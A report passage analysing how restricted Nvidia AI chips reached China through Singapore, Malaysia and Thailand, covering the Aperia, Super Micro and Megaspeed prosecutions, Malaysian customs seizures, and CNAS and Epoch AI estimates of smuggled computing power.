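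Neither sentence commits anyone to a specific export control or number of chips. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding and focused on investment and new business. The vagueness was useful to Singapore, which did not want to choose between the United States and China. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, describes signing as a low-commitment way for Singapore to balance its security ties with Washington against its trade with China.

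Pax Silica grew to 25 members by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank. The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026, India in February and the Philippines in April. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand stayed out. Simanjuntak argues that most Southeast Asian governments preferred bilateral deals, which offered investment and market access without publicly aligning them against China. They also had reason to doubt how far "trusted" status would protect them. In June 2026 the United States abruptly restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, then reversed the decision, and India asked for assurances that it would not happen again.

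Of the five countries that came under the licence requirement of November 2026, only Singapore had signed the declaration. It was a founding signatory, and eleven months later its companies began to need American permission to buy AI chips. The chip trade is a simpler explanation than signing for why the other members avoided restrictions. Singapore and Malaysia handled far more of that trade than the Philippines, and reports of diversion had named both for years.

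## 2025 and 2026: what the smuggling cases show about the routes

Criminal cases supply most of the detailed evidence about how AI chips reach China through third countries. By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore had charged five people and six companies, and Malaysian customs officers had started seizing servers at the country's main airport.

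Only a few of the accused have pleaded guilty, so most of these accounts are still allegations. They also cover only schemes that somebody noticed, so an indictment can describe one route in detail but can't show how many similar shipments got through.

### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, after an anonymous tip about servers that had gone to Malaysia. Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia, a local technology group. The third, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. The case involved servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*.

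The alleged crime was lying to suppliers. According to the charges reported in *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), Aperia's executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies, which is an ordinary business.

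Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so it relied on its own fraud law. Prosecutors have to prove that the stated buyer was not the real user, but not that the chips reached China. The best evidence of the real user may be in whichever country the servers went to next.

Singapore widened the case in 2026, charging Aperia's chief financial officer in April and four companies in July, when police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. On 13 November it charged Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The two companies had acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's fraud. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026)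 dates the transactions from May 2024 to February 2025.

If each server held eight chips, the 917 servers would contain more than 7,000 chips. The alleged resales put the servers two steps away from Dell or Super Micro, which had been told only about Aperia. These charges are separate from Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company that is not among the six charged.

### Chips bought inside the United States

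American prosecutors announced two cases in late 2025 against people who had bought chips in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Florida indictment of two Americans and two Chinese nationals who allegedly exported Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly used a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which had never taken part in a property deal. One of the four ran an electronics company in Alabama and allegedly supplied the chips.

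Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that the group received more than $3.89 million from China. Law enforcement stopped two more exports: ten supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 H200s. Authorities had arrested all four defendants by the time they announced the case in November 2025.

In the other case, Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) reports that the two allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. Both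 pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China, which noted that many of the chips were the model the government had just decided to let Nvidia sell to China.

These two cases show a limit of country restrictions. If the allegations are true, the Florida exports already needed a licence because the chips were going to China, and the group didn't apply for one. A licence requirement for Malaysia would not have changed whether the exports were legal. It would have made them easier to stop, because an American customs officer who found a crate of H100s addressed to Malaysia in 2024 had no reason to expect a licence with it.

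### $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers

The largest case by far began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how the scheme allegedly worked.

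A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them for China. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed the buyer's executives to place the orders, and that the defendants and those executives prepared false records to get the sales approved inside Super Micro.

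The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the company bought. Prosecutors give a firmer figure for one short period, alleging that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Buyers may have been hurrying to beat the Diffusion Rule's quotas, which were due to start on 15 May. In April the United States had also begun requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, which the research group Epoch AI notes gave buyers another reason to turn to smugglers. The shipments could also have been one large order that happened to arrive then.

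The defendants allegedly deceived Super Micro's compliance staff by filling the buyer's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Super Micro audited the warehouses in August 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly set out some of the replicas again before a Commerce Department inspection, while surveillance cameras recorded them. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection and have not said whether it succeeded.

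On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, the owner of a Chinese electronics company. They allege that Shao's companies served as a front for orders on behalf of Megaspeed and customers in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that one of those companies allegedly develops components for Chinese missiles and radar.

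Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Sun's plea makes the general outline of the case more credible but does not establish what Liaw knew. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company said in March that it had cooperated with investigators, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters, and in December it blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process.

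### A $170 million order that fell through

A few days after the first Super Micro charges, prosecutors in Georgia charged three men over an earlier scheme that had failed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* covers events from May 2023 to the spring of 2024. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, from Atlanta, allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a company in Thailand, and 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English allegedly signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

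The seller, a Californian hardware company, became suspicious when English asked it to add two other men to an email thread about the compliance review. One of them, Stanley Yi Zheng, had a company in China, and nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The seller called this "odd" and pointed out that it could not sell to businesses headquartered in China. The chipmaker then tried to confirm for itself who would use the chips in Thailand, but couldn't. The sale fell through, as did a second attempt in April 2024, in which English allegedly ordered 500 servers for a different Thai company.

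The sellers' questions worked here even though exports to Thailand needed no licence and the buyer had signed the right form. Luck also helped, because the conspirators allegedly drew attention to their own Chinese connection. A more careful group might have satisfied the seller, but it would still have needed a convincing user in Thailand for the chipmaker to find.

The charges came more than two years after the first order collapsed. Zheng, English and the third man, Matthew Kelly, were awaiting their first full hearings on the allegations in March 2026. If the sale had gone through and prosecution had taken as long, a Chinese buyer would have started using the servers long before the smugglers were punished.

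### Malaysia starts seizing servers

On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers applied the July 2025 permit rule when they inspected a shipment at Kuala Lumpur's airport and found 30 servers worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million). The servers were labelled in the paperwork as electrical components and were in transit from one Asian country to another without a permit, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

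Customs officials linked the shipment to a syndicate that they believe was behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which they seized 72 servers. They would not name the origin or destination country, so it is unclear whether the shipment was bound for China. They called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment to help with the investigation.

The seizure also fits the broader of the competing readings of the permit rule, under which every shipment needs a permit. Customs treated the missing permit as a violation, and its public account did not rely on proof that the exporter expected the chips to be used in weapons. No court has yet confirmed this reading.

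The two seizures show that the rule is enforced and is not just a gesture towards Washington. But they are small compared with the suspected trade. The October shipment was worth about 0.5 per cent of what the Southeast Asian company bought from Super Micro. Officers also discovered the false description only by inspecting the cargo, and a busy airport can inspect only some of its cargo.

### Megaspeed

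The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited by C4ADS. Investigators have been looking for evidence that some of it went to China.

The suspicions about Megaspeed cover all three ways around the controls: physical diversion, hidden ownership and remote access. Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by Epoch AI, suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres contain tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's real parent was headquartered in China, its purchases have needed licences since November 2023. Megaspeed also allegedly supplied data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). Providing this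 remote access could have been legal at the time, and chips installed in Indonesia could account for some of those missing from Malaysia.

Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Officers could not determine this from company declarations in Singapore and needed records from the United States and the destination countries, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

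The United States had opened its own investigation in 2024. Singapore says it learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when BIS officers visited Megaspeed to check delivered goods and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Singapore police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

The ministry complained that in the months that followed, Super Micro gave limited help and repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI produced little. In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it lacked the evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. Police gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. She left on 26 February. Three weeks later American prosecutors unsealed the charges against Super Micro's co-founder.

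The American authorities may have withheld information because they were still building that case, and prosecutors often avoid sharing evidence before an arrest. But the burden fell on Singapore, the partner state that Washington was asking to do more. Singapore may have lacked records that American investigators already had or could have demanded from an American company. Better cooperation may also have changed nothing, because the American charges do not include Huang either.

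The investigation became a political scandal in November 2026, after news reports of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Some reports also described American suspicions that she had ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies and Reuters could not verify. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that any had occurred, according to *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

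The indictment of 8 December was the first to tie Megaspeed to specific smuggling, but it did not charge the company. Megaspeed says that its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An audit could resolve the question of the missing chips if outsiders can check that the servers are real and working.

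Malaysia's trade ministry has not cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and is checking with customs whether they re-exported chips lawfully. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the investigation would continue after the US blacklisting.

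### Congress asks how Commerce handled the case

BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025 and blacklisted it 17 months later. Senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick what had happened in between. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), they wanted to know whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department. They requested documents by 1 December but, as members of the minority party, could not force Lutnick to provide them.

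The departments had partly answered this question in their joint statement of 16 November, when they said that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June visit. Singapore was sending requests about the matter to the Justice Department and the FBI from September 2025, and in December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the investigation behind the new indictment had lasted more than a year. It therefore looks unlikely that the government dropped the case altogether.

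The Democrats' questions about Commerce are harder to dismiss. BIS can blacklist a company while a criminal case is open, and it needed only a significant risk of diversion to do so. It may have waited to avoid interfering with the prosecutors' work. But until the blacklisting, a supplier with no suspicions could have sold servers to Megaspeed for a data centre in Malaysia without seeking US government approval. The public timeline does not show whether officials delayed for good reasons, by oversight or under pressure.

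### What C4ADS found in public records

For a September 2026 study, C4ADS searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It identified three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips "likely" reach users in China: purchases by universities and research institutes, shipments through Southeast Asia, and companies with obscure owners. The evidence is stronger for some of these pathways than for others.

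Chinese records show that universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers that lacked the usual credentials. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The records are good evidence that restricted chips were still reaching the kind of user the controls are meant to exclude, but they don't show which countries the chips came through.

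The trade data show 50 shipments routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. On average, each was worth about $268,000, less than a single one of the servers that Malaysian customs seized in October. The method can find only shipments whose records mention the chips, so it would miss a consignment described as electrical components. The data therefore probably overrepresent small or careless traders.

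The case for the third pathway is based on Megaspeed's ownership. Ties between its owners and China would be a reason to investigate, but would not show that a particular chip had gone to China.

C4ADS believes its figures almost certainly understate the trade. This is reasonable, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips mentioned in the documents. The purchases and shipments it counted total about $15 million, well under 1 per cent of the alleged Super Micro purchases. The study is more useful for showing that several routes were open at once than for judging which carried the most chips.

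### Which checks worked

| Check | Where it failed or allegedly failed | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's written statement | Aperia, Super Micro and the Thai orders | Gave Singapore a basis for fraud charges |
| Seller's or chipmaker's questions | Super Micro, where insiders allegedly supplied false records | The first Thai order |
| Audit after delivery | Super Micro's audit of August 2025 | No clear success among these cases |
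| Customs inspection | The 400 A100s that left the United States | Malaysia in June and October 2026 |
| Tips and investigations | Often came after the chips had gone | Aperia, and the last two Florida shipments |

The written statement did little to stop smugglers, since they could sign it as easily as honest buyers. It was useful later because prosecutors then had a specific lie to prove.

Questioning the buyer worked better, but only if the people asking wanted the truth. The Californian seller in the Thai case risked losing a $170 million order by asking. At Super Micro, the accused executives wanted the sales to go through, and colleagues allegedly gave compliance staff false information. More thorough internal paperwork would have done little to stop a co-founder who was allegedly helping to falsify it.

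That makes outside checks more important, and the replicas show that inspectors need to do more than count boxes, because they can mistake a replica for a server. Inspectors who ask to see the servers running have a much better chance of catching the fraud, and they can compare the building's electricity use with what the chips should need. At roughly $50,000 per chip including the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. That many H100s would draw up to 35 megawatts for the processors alone, far more than a warehouse full of unopened crates would use.

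A licence requirement would have let officials ask about the building before the servers left. BIS would have seen one company in Southeast Asia ordering billions of dollars of servers and could have refused to approve more until it had inspected the first ones. But the same false records could have deceived BIS, and smaller orders would have attracted less attention. The cases are stronger evidence for checking large buyers before delivery than for requiring a licence for every buyer in a country.

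The smuggling cases can't show how often any of these checks work. A company that turns down a suspicious order seldom announces it, and the $170 million order became public only because prosecutors brought charges two years later. Successful smugglers have even more reason to keep quiet.

### The dispute over Nvidia's checks

Nvidia has long said that it complies with the controls and cannot track its products after they are sold. Critics argue that it should have asked more questions before selling them. In October 2026, American officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026).

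Megaspeed is the hardest case for Nvidia to explain. Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month after Commerce investigators asked for records of Nvidia's direct and indirect sales to it. The server maker Super Micro says it had blocked Megaspeed, one of the region's largest buyers, in February, four months before Nvidia did, though Super Micro has its own reputation to protect.

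Jensen Huang told Congress in early December 2026 that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Prosecutors unsealed their indictment the following week. His statement is compatible with the indictment because prosecutors had evidence that Nvidia may not have seen, including private messages between Liaw and Shao. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. It has delayed a quarterly financial report while it examines possible export-control violations and reviews its disclosures. No prosecutor has accused Nvidia of a crime in these cases.

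In the failed Thai order, the chipmaker, which prosecutors did not name, was not the seller, but it still tried to verify the end user and could not. A chipmaker can therefore check at least some large orders placed with other companies before they ship, which weakens the argument that it can do little once a server maker takes over the sale. It cannot check every small resale, and it is less likely to discover that an approved buyer is a front.

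Blocking a buyer by name also doesn't stop it from ordering through other companies. Shao allegedly hid orders for Megaspeed this way, so a supplier could have refused to sell to Megaspeed and still supplied it. To prevent this, suppliers would have to find out who was paying for the servers and where they were going.

### Why the same countries recur

Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand appear repeatedly in these cases partly because they had many legitimate buyers and no licence requirement until November 2026. Singapore is often where the chips are bought and billed rather than where they are delivered. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. Businesses there paid for many more that were shipped elsewhere. Most of this is ordinary regional purchasing,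 but officials in the country where the buyer is billed may have no servers to inspect, while those in the country that receives the servers may know little about the buyer. Malaysia was poorly placed to find out more about these buyers because it still lacked good records of its chip importers in late 2026.

Local law also posed little risk to smugglers, at least until Singapore began bringing fraud charges and Malaysia introduced its permit rule. American prosecutors posed a greater risk, although they can charge people abroad but often cannot arrest them, as the two fugitives in the Super Micro case show.

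Several of the alleged organisers lived in the United States. The Florida and Gatekeeper cases began with American front companies or dealers, and the largest case centres on a co-founder of an American manufacturer. Restrictions on Malaysia or Thailand can make the last part of such a route harder to use, but they don't remove the people who supply it.

Investigators also tend to look where they have already found smuggling, so the higher number of cases in Singapore and Malaysia may partly reflect more attention from police, reporters and customs officers. The C4ADS trade data also include Vietnam and India, which prosecutors had not named as routes in these cases.

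## How much computing power reached China: the estimates of 2023 to 2026

Smugglers don't report their sales, so every figure for the AI chips that reached China illegally is an estimate. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power.

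An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers convert a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as more than two. A smuggler who switches from H100s to B200s can therefore double the computing power without moving more chips.

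### What researchers can count

Criminal cases and customs seizures give the firmest figures, but they cover only smugglers who were caught. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), and another 30 in October. If each server held eight chips, the two seizures stopped about 800 chips, well under 1 per cent of Epoch's median estimate for 2025 alone. Indictments cover much more, but their largest figures often describe what the accused bought rather than what reached China. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of purchases but specify only $510 million of shipments to China.

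Resale offers are easier to find because selling the chips is legal in China. CNAS searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives roughly 100,000 chips. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and buyers of thousands of chips usually negotiate directly with a supplier. Chips on sale in China may also leave the country. In November 2026, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claimed to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. At least one said it got them from Malaysia.

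Investigators can also compare the number of chips a company bought with the number in its data centres. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or in a building that nobody checked. This method needs good records of both purchases and sites, which outsiders have for very few companies.

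*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which Juniewicz wrote for Epoch in September 2026, compares national trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference if traders disguised the servers when they left Malaysia but declared them correctly in China, where the traders had less to fear.

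But ordinary trade also produces such gaps. One country may record where a machine was made and the other where it went first, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can appear in only one set of figures. Broad customs categories also mix AI servers with ordinary ones. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or just over a quarter of Epoch's median.

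Nvidia's revenue by country is a poorer guide to how much computing power reached China, because it reflects where the company sent its bills. CNAS pointed out that Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and doubted that the region needed so many chips, but nearly all of the products billed to Singapore went elsewhere.

### From hundreds of chips to 140,000

In October 2023 CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of restricted chips into China that year, or possibly the low thousands. It thought a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year, and gave even odds that such an effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024.

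By June 2025, CNAS believed the effort had happened on a much larger scale. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large orders directly from server makers or chipmakers, and send on part of what they receive.

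For each route, CNAS multiplied quantities such as the number of front companies, the size of their orders and the share they re-exported. It did not know any of these precisely, so it gave each a range and repeated the calculation many times, with a computer picking random values from the ranges each time. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the total, but it cannot correct a range that is wrong.

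CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the AI training computing power China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. Its figure of 140,000 smuggled chips gives a false impression of precision when quoted alone.

Prices are a rough check on these estimates. Vendors in Shenzhen charged about twice the usual price in 2023. According to CNAS, smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. The lower markup suggests that supply had grown a great deal, although Epoch AI still allows for resale prices one and a half to two times what manufacturers charged.

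### How Epoch reached 660,000

Epoch estimated the flow of smuggled chips into China in two ways, one based on chips that left lawful supply chains outside China and the other based on the market inside China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch listed allegations from 2024 and 2025 totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, with 141,000 H100-equivalents from Super Micro and 111,000 from chips missing at Megaspeed. Epoch then allowed for the possibility that only half of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. It also assumed that about a fifth of what remained was false or exaggerated.

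Finally, Epoch adjusted its estimate for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and reporters had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the total, with a median of 25 per cent (a footnote gives the upper end as 60 per cent). It based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expected a higher detection rate than for some other kinds of smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

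In a simplified calculation, the total depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the other figures add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Removing a fifth for bad reports leaves 153,000. If the detection rate is 25 per cent, the total is about 610,000, fairly close to the median of 530,000 in Epoch's full simulation. At 10 per cent the total is 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it is 190,000. Epoch's range for the diversion estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for almost all of that range.

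The 25 per cent figure could be too high or too low. According to CNAS, one American export-control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, so investigators could easily have missed a lot. But very large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones, and two cases make up most of the known total. Multiplying that total by four therefore implies either several more schemes of that size or a very large number of small ones.

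Epoch AI's further claim that the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents is too strong. No prosecutor has charged Megaspeed, and Epoch's own model includes the possibility that the company diverted nothing. If we exclude Megaspeed and count half of the Super Micro servers, the known cases come to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The other 200,000 or so would have to come from undocumented smuggling.

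For its resale estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by how much each sells. *The Wall Street Journal* had counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* nearly 100. Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips had reached China in those months, almost $400 million of them through one seller. Epoch then added about a fifth for chips that buyers imported without a vendor. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

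Epoch averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The final range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and its lower end is higher than that of either estimate alone. Averaging narrows the range because a very low draw from one estimate seldom coincides with a very low draw from the other. This is reasonable if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons, but both rely on news investigations and they share five cases, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's range.

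The table gives medians with 90 per cent ranges, as Epoch AI lists them. The ChinaTalk figures are by its analyst Aqib Zakaria.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

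The three groups' estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch based its resale estimate on CNAS's method. The estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on computing power, because Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

Random inspections could replace much of this guesswork. In 2023 CNAS calculated how many chips an inspector would have to check to have a given chance of finding at least one missing:

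number of checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

Here p is the desired probability, N the number of smuggled chips and S the total number of exported chips. If 10,000 out of a million chips had been smuggled, 229 random checks would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. To make these checks, inspectors would need a register of where every chip was supposed to be, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had none.

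### What share of China's computing power?

If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, other sources supplied about 1.3 million. With that figure held fixed, smuggling's share would be about 18 per cent under Epoch's low estimate of 290,000 and about 55 per cent under its high estimate of 1.6 million. These percentages are calculated from Epoch's figures, not published by Epoch, and they ignore the uncertainty in the 1.3 million, which is also an estimate.

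All the H20s that China legally imported before the April 2025 ban came to around 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. That median is only about 3 per cent of global AI computing power, roughly what the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025.

Smuggled chips may matter more to Chinese developers than their share of China's computing power suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, but only when measured by rated speed, which may not reflect how the chips perform in use. According to CNAS, only two of the 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known were trained on Chinese chips.

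None of the totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (November 2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces can show which chips a developer used, but not whether the developer rented them abroad, for example in Malaysia, or bought them from a smuggler.

Epoch's estimate also runs only through the end of 2025. Since then, prosecutors have disrupted several large operations, and the US government has loosened its rules on selling the H200 to China. Both changes could have reduced smuggling, so the 2025 figure isn't a reliable guide to later periods.

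### The jump in shipments to Malaysia

Malaysia imported more than $2.74 billion of graphics processors, the category that includes AI chips, from Taiwan in April 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Imports totaled $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware reported a similar jump in Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia, from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025.

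Many observers suspected smuggling, but the chips had several possible destinations. At the price per chip implied by Epoch's figures for Super Micro, $6.45 billion would buy about 200,000 chips. The processors alone would need between 140 and 290 megawatts, depending on the model. That is a lot of electricity, but a country building several large data centres could supply it. Alibaba's cloud business opened its third Malaysian data centre in July 2025, according to TrendForce.

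Some of the chips were probably parts for servers that Malaysian factories then exported lawfully. TrendForce notes that Super Micro had a new plant in Johor that could make up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also assembled racks in Johor. At full output, the Super Micro plant would have used all of April's imports if each rack contained about $550,000 of hardware. In the spring of 2025, buyers also had reason to order early because they still expected the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas to start in mid-May.

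The Chinese customs data give a rough upper estimate of onward trade. Malaysia's imports from Taiwan came to $11.3 billion in 2024 and the first four months of 2025. The unexplained server trade with China was $3.2 billion over all of 2024 and 2025, or 28 per cent of those imports, and the percentage would be lower if the rest of 2025's imports were included. The true amount could be higher than this estimate, because smugglers may also have hidden servers from Chinese customs or sent them through Hong Kong. The figures suggest that most of the chips stayed in Malaysia or left lawfully, but smuggling could still have been worth billions of dollars.

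Chips that stayed in Malaysia were not necessarily used by Malaysians, and trade statistics do not distinguish between local and foreign users. Tom's Hardware described a Chinese AI company that rented servers in a Malaysian data centre and brought in its training data on hard drives. The company first signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore, and later had to register a company in Malaysia to avoid scrutiny.

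### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia used to say that "there is no evidence of chip diversion," a claim that Tom's Hardware quoted and contrasted with the black market in China.

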